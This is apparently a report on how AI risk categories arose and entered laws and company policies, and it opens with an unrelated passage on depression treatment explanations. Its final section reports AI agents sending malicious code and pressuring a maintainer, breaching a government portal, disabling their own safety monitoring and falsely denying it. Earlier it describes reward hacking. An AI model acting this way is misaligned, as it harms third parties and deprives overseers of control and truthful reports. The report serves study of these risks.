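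*The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome* (Henrich, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for a more direct test. A clinician would tell patients with major depression either that depression is a brain disorder or that it comes from suppressed emotions. For four weeks, patients would then either take a pill that causes a dry mouth but does not reach the brain, or write about emotional experiences. This made four groups, and a fifth would receive no treatment. Neither treatment should do much beyond raising expectations, so the researchers could see whether patients improved more when the treatment matched the explanation. The trial ended in September 2023 with 150 patients enrolled, according to DecenTrialz's *The modulatory role of communicated treatment rationale on treatment expectation effects*. The trial excluded people with severe depression, for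 whom a loss of hope may be most dangerous.

Larger studies with a follow-up are feasible. In a trial of more than 7,500 adults, a ten-minute online programme reduced symptoms of depression four weeks later (University of Texas, *10-Minute Digital Program Reduces Symptoms of Depression in Landmark Trial*). In another study, people who learned to see their past depression as a sign of strength made more progress towards their goals (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists developed a 20-minute tool to help people reframe their depression*). Neither study compared biological explanations with other kinds, but researchers could measure symptoms and behaviour in the same way after giving people a disease message or a signal message.

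### What patients gain from the medical diagnosis

Supporters of the medical approach can point to benefits that experiments on attitudes do not measure, such as access to treatment. Sally may need a diagnosis of major depressive disorder before her insurer will cover a drug or psychotherapy. If she could not otherwise afford treatment, coverage probably matters more to her than a small loss of optimism.

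A shared diagnosis also lets researchers compare studies. The signal trial did without one, and Ronald Pies, commenting on Aftab's article, wrote that nobody could tell how many of the trial's participants, if any, had ever had major depressive disorder. Henrich and colleagues used a standard diagnostic interview, so other researchers can look for similar patients and repeat their trial.

Both benefits come from the diagnosis, which makes no claim about serotonin or genes, while the pessimism and the loss of empathy come from the biological explanation. A clinician could therefore give Sally the diagnosis, bill her insurer and still tell her that losing her job probably contributed and that people often recover. However, the diagnosis and the explanation may be harder to separate in politics, because public belief that depression is a brain disease may have helped to win research money and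 better insurance laws.

In the experiments, however, relief from blame came from the biological explanation itself. It matters most to patients who think they are weak or lazy, and to families who have been told they caused the illness. Such patients may accept help only after learning that depression is an illness, and for them some added pessimism might be a reasonable tradeoff. A patient who does not blame herself and is about to start psychotherapy has less to gain from a biological explanation, and it may lower her expectations of the therapy.

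## 1960 to 2022: how misalignment, misuse and structural risk became separate subjects

The first warnings about AI did not divide the risk into kinds. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the common belief that people will always control a machine because people made it. His example was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who had written it.

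Wiener worried most about speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, its operator may be able to switch it off but not know in time that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with working muscles falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

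An analyst today would call the gap between the rules and the country's wishes misalignment. If the country had built the machine because it feared that a rival would build one first, the analyst would also identify a structural risk. Wiener discussed the gap at length but did not treat it as one category among several.

The people who later organised the field do not seem to have started from Wiener's article. Many of them gathered on LessWrong, a web forum, where the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* presents the article's overlap with the forum's themes as a striking discovery.

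### From fast machines to superintelligence

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern research on misalignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Yudkowsky wrote about AI systems that could improve their own design and so become far more capable than people. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about such a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth and then space into paperclip factories, because its goal gives it no reason to stop.

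Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the reasoning in two steps. First, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone will not make it care about people. Second, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. In Wiener's example, the factory owner notices the problem too late. If the factory were superintelligent, it would also try to keep him from stopping it.

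This argument shows that a superintelligent system could be dangerous without malice, but not how likely anyone is to build one, or that the training methods engineers use would produce a system with a single fixed goal. Most academics ignored it for years. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that they had considered the subject "very fringe". Even a sympathetic computer scientist would have had trouble designing an experiment on it.

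### Five problems for machine-learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave such a scientist five problems to work on. The six-author paper, led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google, used the example of a cleaning robot to illustrate how each problem could lead to accidents.

| Problem | How a cleaning robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
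| Reward hacking | It earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It has to decide what is rubbish, but its owner has no time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It learned to clean in an office and behaves dangerously in a factory |

None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still study why a robot switches off its camera. But each problem also has a more alarming version. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a system cleverer than its supervisors. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, a London AI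 company owned by Google, released a set of small simulated worlds for testing several of these problems, which a graduate student could run on an ordinary computer. The problems were doable in Fujimura's sense, much like those that had drawn biologists to the oncogene theory.

According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. The writer sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary subjects such as self-driving car crashes. It partly worked, but it also made the term less specific. A fellow director at the institute, for example, called himself an AI safety researcher without meaning that he worked on extinction. People who did work on it therefore began to speak of "AI existential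 safety".

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) shows how far the field broadened. It sorted 1,780 safety papers by the risks they address, and the largest group concerned faulty design and testing, including poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and unreliable benchmarks. Such work is useful, but a method that stops a simulated robot from breaking vases may not restrain a system that can predict what its overseers will check. The 2016 paper made the problem testable, so researchers could make progress on it without settling whether Bostrom was right.

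### A separate agenda for misuse

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the risks of misuse roughly as *Concrete Problems* had set out the risks of accidents. It covered attacks on computers, physical attacks (such as those with drones) and political attacks (such as faked videos and mass surveillance). The researchers argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible and many harder to trace. For example, a fraudster might need an hour to research one victim and write a convincing email, while a program could research a thousand people and send each a different one.

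The remedies also differed from those for accidents. Making a system more reliable does not stop criminals from misusing it, and may make it more useful to them. The report therefore recommended that researchers consider possible misuse before publishing, and that they borrow practices from computer security. A year later, the AI company OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

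The 2018 report left out harms that arise between actors without malicious aims, and gave the example of companies that neglect safety to beat each other. It called these threats real and urgent but beyond its scope. This was a reasonable way to keep a long report manageable, but it left harm from competition outside both the agenda for accidents and the agenda for deliberate attacks.

Although the subjects became separate, some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2018 report. Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, then took up structural risk, which the report had set aside.

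### Which change would have prevented the harm?

In February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, because technology can do great harm even when it works properly and nobody misuses it. Some historians think Europe's railways helped bring about the First World War because their timetables were so tightly connected that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made it dangerous to wait. Historians still dispute this account, but if it is right, the danger would have remained even with better trains and well-meaning railway managers.

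Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what change would have reduced the harm. From the misuse perspective, it is a change in a malicious person's motives or access, and from the accident perspective, it is a more careful or competent engineer. The structural perspective applies when changing any one person would leave the risk about the same.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear submarines. A country that can hide its submarines can retaliate after any attack, so it does not need to strike first in a crisis. If AI made submarines easy to find, the country's president would fear losing them and be tempted to strike first. Replacing the president would help only a little, since the next one would face the same pressure. There is no malicious user to remove, and a more accurate system would increase the danger. An agreement between rival countries not to track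 each other's submarines, or a new way of hiding them, could reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that nobody knows how plausible this scenario is.

Their main example, the Uber crash, passes the test less clearly, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if a single engineer had insisted on leaving the emergency brake on. The structural claim holds better for crashes in general. Suppose ten companies test cars under the same commercial pressure, and each has a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash in a given year, for an average of one crash a year. An engineer who removes all the risk at one company lowers the average to 0.9, while a law that halves the risk at every company lowers it to 0.5. An investigator explaining one death and a legislator trying to reduce deaths can therefore apply the same test and reach different answers.

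Zwetsloot and Dafoe also considered some outcomes outside security structural, including monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. They gave researchers no list of experiments comparable to the five problems of 2016. Instead, they called for countries to agree on common rules, which takes far longer than an experiment such as training a simulated robot. Later theorists have developed the idea of structural risk much further.

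### The field of AI ethics

Other researchers were already studying jobs, privacy and the power of large companies under the name of AI ethics. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) points out that this work and AI safety had separate origins. Safety grew out of fears that AI would escape human control. Fairness research began with data-mining specialists who noticed bias in automated decisions, and it grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 on racial inequality in software that courts used to assess defendants. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency developed into the field's main conference, which first met in 2018.

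AI ethics had technical problems of its own. Suppose a program labels the defendants in two groups of 100 as likely or unlikely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program labels high risk | 60 | 24 |
| High-risk labels that are correct | 40 (67%) | 16 (67%) |
| Reoffenders it catches | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Harmless people it labels high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

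The program meets two standards of fairness but fails a third, because a harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get the wrong label. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can meet all three. Choosing which standard matters most is a political decision as well as a mathematical one.

Other research in AI ethics was harder to put into numbers. Researchers studied the low pay and disturbing work of people who label data for AI systems, and asked who profits from those systems. They often criticised the companies that employed AI researchers. Timnit Gebru had helped to show that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. She left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024),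 the sociologist Jenna Burrell and the ethicist Jacob Metcalf, who edited a 2024 journal issue on power in AI, said that even interdisciplinary computing conferences discouraged authors from writing about power.

The two fields came to see each other as rivals. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised groups. Engineers reply that they can't work out from a demand for justice what to change in a model. The first complaint assumes that both fields compete for the same limited resources. This may be truer of public attention than of donations, since a donor who fears extinction might not otherwise have paid for research on bias. The second complaint is valid for some papers but not for research on fairness, which defines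 exactly what engineers should measure.

They also disagree about the word "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that people who fear extinction speak of a danger to all humanity, while their critics ask "safety for whom?" Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining AI safety as preventing harm from AI, which would include a study of a biased hiring program. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

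### Who paid for the safety field

Private donors paid for much of the safety field's growth. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a landmark, and that same month Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The foundation Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the foundation.

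Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good. It began with work such as providing malaria nets and later gave priority to threats to humanity's long-term future. Its donors also pay for much of the training of new researchers. Applications to one such programme, MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years.

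Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community maintains itself. They found four activities that reinforce one another: community building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums' debates about the future. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student gets both the reasons to worry and the career advice from a source they already trust. Prizes can draw in people from outside the community, since they pay anyone who works on a question it has chosen.

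Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on public debate. Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums through his Future Fund. Some computer science professors used its grants to take a term off teaching without asking about the ideas behind the money. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would collapse too, but two years later it was larger than ever, so it did not depend on a single donor.

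The study shows how the community recruits people and spreads its ideas. It does not show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other fields in the same depth. Their own article appeared in the journal issue that Burrell and Metcalf edited and whose contributors reviewed one another's work. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) rejects the charge of insularity because people in many countries and professions share the community's concerns. But he counts some people who have never called themselves members, and counting such people would make any community look more open.

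Closeness does practical harm if friends accept one another's results without checking them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for an independent test of the main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, and found none. Ten papers are too few for a firm estimate, and Navaie judged them alone. He also found serious discussion of limitations in nine of the ten.

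### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by the terms it used, and classified authors by their papers. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out those with only one paper.

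In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations joined two people from the same field, compared with about 50 percent if authors had chosen partners at random. But 51 percent of the regular authors had used terms from both fields in their papers. The calculation seems to have either dropped these authors or assigned each of them to one field, because the published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network fit together exactly if there was no mixed category. Either way, the 83.1 percent figure exaggerates the separation between the fields.

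The other results are also weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the fields, which suggests that the fields are connected mainly through a few people. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. They also counted the pairs of authors who could be linked in five steps from co-author to co-author. This was possible for 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is good evidence of a gap. Yet only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics could be linked, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to link to one another than to safety researchers.

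Misuse and structural risk appear in both the safety and the ethics search terms used by Roytburg and Miller. They counted "AI misuse", "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom" as safety terms, alongside terms for misalignment, and "deepfakes", "job automation" and "power asymmetry" as ethics terms. A researcher who wanted to study how competition between companies affects both accidents and wages would have to read two literatures, whose authors seldom write together.

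The subjects may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their safety papers with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and found that the language of the two sets had grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. Both fields now study unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some of the similarity may come from AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound more alike.

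### The defence of the safety field

Defenders of the safety field say that it built its own institutions because nobody else would take the danger seriously. The record supports them for the early years. Wiener published his warning in a leading scientific journal, but 40 years later no university department specialised in the problem. Transformer reports that safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, and that federal agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research. Without private donors, governments and companies might have found hardly any specialists to hire when they began looking after 2022.

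Donors did not create this concern, which was neglected before they funded it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made their arguments more than a decade before the large grants, and reward hacking has since appeared in working systems. The earlier neglect is not evidence that the danger is real, since universities also neglect many bad ideas.

The defence explains less about the later years. By 2021, according to Dean and colleagues, workshops on AI safety had become a regular part of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing through the usual academic channels: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. None of them said that conferences had rejected their work.

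## 2023 to 2026: which AI risks entered laws, company policies and government institutes

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and governments that had paid little attention to AI risk now had to decide which dangers to act on. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) summed these up as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system, and misalignment is the usual explanation of how that could happen. All three framings were therefore on the agenda, though the structural one was grouped with every other harm to society.

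Delegates at the UK AI summit discussed misuse, unexpected abilities in new models, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Their discussion of cyberattacks seems to have been limited to criminals and terrorists, although many American officials worried more about China. Britain had made an effort to invite China, and a quarrel between rival states would have disrupted the summit. The delegates therefore had a diplomatic reason to avoid discussing rivalry between states, which is one of the main subjects of structural risk.

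AI's effects on society caused the most argument. In a speech on the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London met at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them to Bletchley. British officials replied that the G7 and other international bodies were already discussing the wider issues. That was true, but governments announced new institutions at the summit.

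### From safety to security

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own within its standards agency. Both institutes were to test advanced models, which works better for some risks than for others. For example, a tester can ask a model to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets, but such a test cannot show whether the developer rushed the model's release to beat a competitor.

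In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department told the centre to look at "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses.

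Both bodies kept their testing work and their voluntary agreements with companies. The misuse framing gained most from the change because it was closest to the work security officials already did. The British institute continued to study misalignment, including whether models deceive or escape their overseers, but it explicitly dropped bias from its work.

### What company frameworks measure

Companies had meanwhile begun to write their own rules. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a limit for it. It tests each new model for that ability, and if the model comes close to the limit, the company must add safeguards before going further.

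Most of the limits concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to automate AI research. OpenAI also tracked persuasion at first, but dropped it in April 2025. In the same revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more careful than the competitor. The framework therefore treats competition as a possible reason to relax the rules, but sets no limit or test for competition itself.

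Google DeepMind published the most explicit division of the subject in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, sorts severe risks from advanced AI into four areas according to what drives the harm. One area is mistakes, and the paper's example is a power cut that happens while an AI agent is running the grid. The same example can be extended to the other three areas.

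| Area | What drives the harm | How the power cut might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hostile user | A saboteur tells the agent to overload the lines |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | The agent knows that the developer would forbid the overload, and hides it |
| Mistakes | A complicated world | The agent does not know that a line needs repair, and burns it out |
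| Structural risks | Incentives and culture, with no single party at fault | Every grid operator cuts its spare capacity to match the others' prices |

The researchers define structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did in 2019, but their test covers changes to a single AI system as well as to a single person. They set aside mistakes and structural risks and spend the rest of the paper on misuse and misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, should deal with mistakes, and that structural risks need responses from society that a developer cannot supply.

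Dafoe co-wrote the paper, so ignorance can't explain the omission. This division of labour is sensible for a paper about technical methods, but it only works if somebody else takes up what the paper leaves out, and an AI company is better placed than most to know how competition affects its own decisions.

Companies do mention wider harms when they address the public. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 25 documents from each of the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The documents listed many dangers, from bias and false information to bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. The companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would be accountable for actual harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical"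 as possible.

The structural argument is for rules that bind every company. Shared responsibility sounds similar, but it may not bind anyone. De and colleagues interpreted the documents without counting how often each risk appeared, so their study is better evidence of how companies talk about responsibility than of which risks they put first.

### California and New York: a single incident

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, the first American state law on the most advanced models. The state's legislators wrote that companies had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but did not all report consistently. The law therefore requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, to publish their frameworks. It thus wrote into law much of what the companies had already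 chosen to measure.

The law requires these developers to assess "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, such a risk has to meet three conditions. It must be foreseeable and material. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, "arising from a single incident". And in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

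- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list covers misuse and misalignment, which the legislators call "malicious uses and malfunctions" in their opening findings. The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up over many smaller incidents. Suppose a model acting without supervision defrauds 20,000 businesses of $100,000 each over a year. The total loss is $2 billion, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. A hundred deaths spread over ten accidents would not count either, even if the same race to release had caused all ten.

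MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", under which the 20,000 frauds could have counted as one scheme. That draft set the threshold at 100 people. By the time the California Assembly analysed the bill in September 2025, the threshold had fallen to 50 and only "single incident" remained. Legislators had made the bill stricter about large disasters while narrowing its coverage of harm that accumulates over many incidents.

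One argument for the narrow wording is that a company must be able to tell in advance what it has to assess, and a court must be able to decide whether it did. The remedy in SB 53 is also more structural than the definition. The law requires every large developer to publish a framework, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage against a careless one, and it calls for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But the findings mention competition between developers only as a benefit that more transparency would encourage.

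New York eventually adopted nearly the same law as California. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the release ban and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "single incident". Falls in share prices do not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

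New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

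### Two meanings of "systemic"

The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the European market and can spread widely. The term sounds closer to structural risk than "catastrophic risk" does, but the definition fits risks from competition badly because they are not specific to what any one model can do.

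The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply. Its safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
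- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For any other risk, the company has more freedom. It must list these risks, using examples that include privacy, discrimination, economic security, democratic processes and "concentration of power", and then decide which of them are systemic risks of its model. A company could consider concentration of power, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and assess it no further.

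The rules on measurement also favour the four compulsory risks. For each of these, the company must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do. Companies may use other criteria only for the remaining risks, and only where such levels are unsuitable. The drafters also listed acceptable kinds of test, including question sets, simulated attacks and trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and suggested at least 20 working days for most of them. Evaluators should have a relevant doctorate, have published a test or have three years' experience. The code thus writes into regulation standard methods, of the kind that spread the oncogene theory, and the qualifications of the people who may use them.

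The drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one in March 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports. They seem to have reasoned that risks to human rights do not come mainly from the abilities that set the most powerful models apart. A small, old program, for example, can reject job applicants unfairly. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) counters that the AI Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and bias among its examples. The Act gives both readings some support, because it requires a link to high-impact capabilities and also mentions rights.

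Three chairs and six vice chairs drafted the safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). One of the chairs was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report's 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on systemic risks, which arise when a whole society uses AI, covers lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The first edition, in January 2025, also classed market concentration and environmental damage as systemic risks.

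Bengio led work on both texts, but only the one without legal force has a main category for society-wide effects. The difference is probably due more to the legal definition he had to work with than to his own view of the risks.

| Text | Term | What it covers | Place of jobs, power and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | None in the definition |
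| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risk | The same | None in the definition |
| EU code | Systemic risk | Risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models | Power and economic security are examples to consider |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Systemic risk | Effects of wide use on society | Jobs have their own chapter, but the report binds nobody |

Misalignment's success in these texts is partly the spread of a phrase, "loss of control". *All Governances Papers*, from Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, notes that the phrase now appears in California's SB 53, the EU code, a US Senate bill and several company policies, but that policymakers share no usable understanding of it. The EU code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user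 without explaining what that involves. It is unclear whether an agent that ignores one instruction to stop but obeys the next would count.

### What published classifications mention

One possible reason legislators passed over structural risk is that experts seldom raise it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to check how often they do. By March 2025 it had collected 65 published classifications of AI risk and sorted the 1,612 risks in them into 24 kinds. The table shows some of the kinds most relevant here.

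| Kind of risk | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 3% |
| Failures of governance | 30% | 4% |
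| Competition between developers or states | 21% | 1% |

Discrimination is the most frequently mentioned of the 24 kinds of risk, yet it is in neither American definition nor on the EU's compulsory list. Concentration of power is mentioned almost as often as misalignment. Legislators therefore did not simply copy what experts mention most. Competition, the part of structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe stressed in their account of the Uber crash, appears in only about 14 of the 65 documents.

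These are counts of mentions, and a classifier who lists a risk may think it minor. The broader totals can also mislead, because a category that combines more kinds of risk gives a document more chances to be counted. Social, economic and environmental harms, which combine six kinds of risk, appear in 76 percent of the documents, and misuse, which combines three, appears in 71 percent.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the stories about AI in three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants governments to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates growth and regards regulation as the real threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, gives priority to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg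 and Papyshev argue that such stories make the future look fixed, which narrows the choices that governments consider.

The laws of 2025 do not follow any of the three manifestos. California required companies to publish and follow the kind of framework that the largest of them already had, rather than halting development, leaving it alone or handing control to communities. This suggests that company practice shaped the wording of the law more than the manifestos did, though three texts cannot show what influenced a law. Andreessen's position has more in common with the American decision to remove "safety" from the institute's name.

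### The events of 2026

The laws were written largely in expectation of harm, but 2026 brought more evidence of what models could do. In April a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. In December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result made a general worry about misuse more concrete by putting a price on a simulated attack.

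The same institute accidentally produced one of the year's clearest cases of misalignment. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked as often as before. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

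By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. California's list of critical safety incidents would probably not have covered this breach, because its item on unauthorised access covers only stealing or tampering with a model, and only if someone is hurt.

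On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. California requires reports of models that deceive their developer to get round its monitoring, but only where this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether a case meets that threshold.

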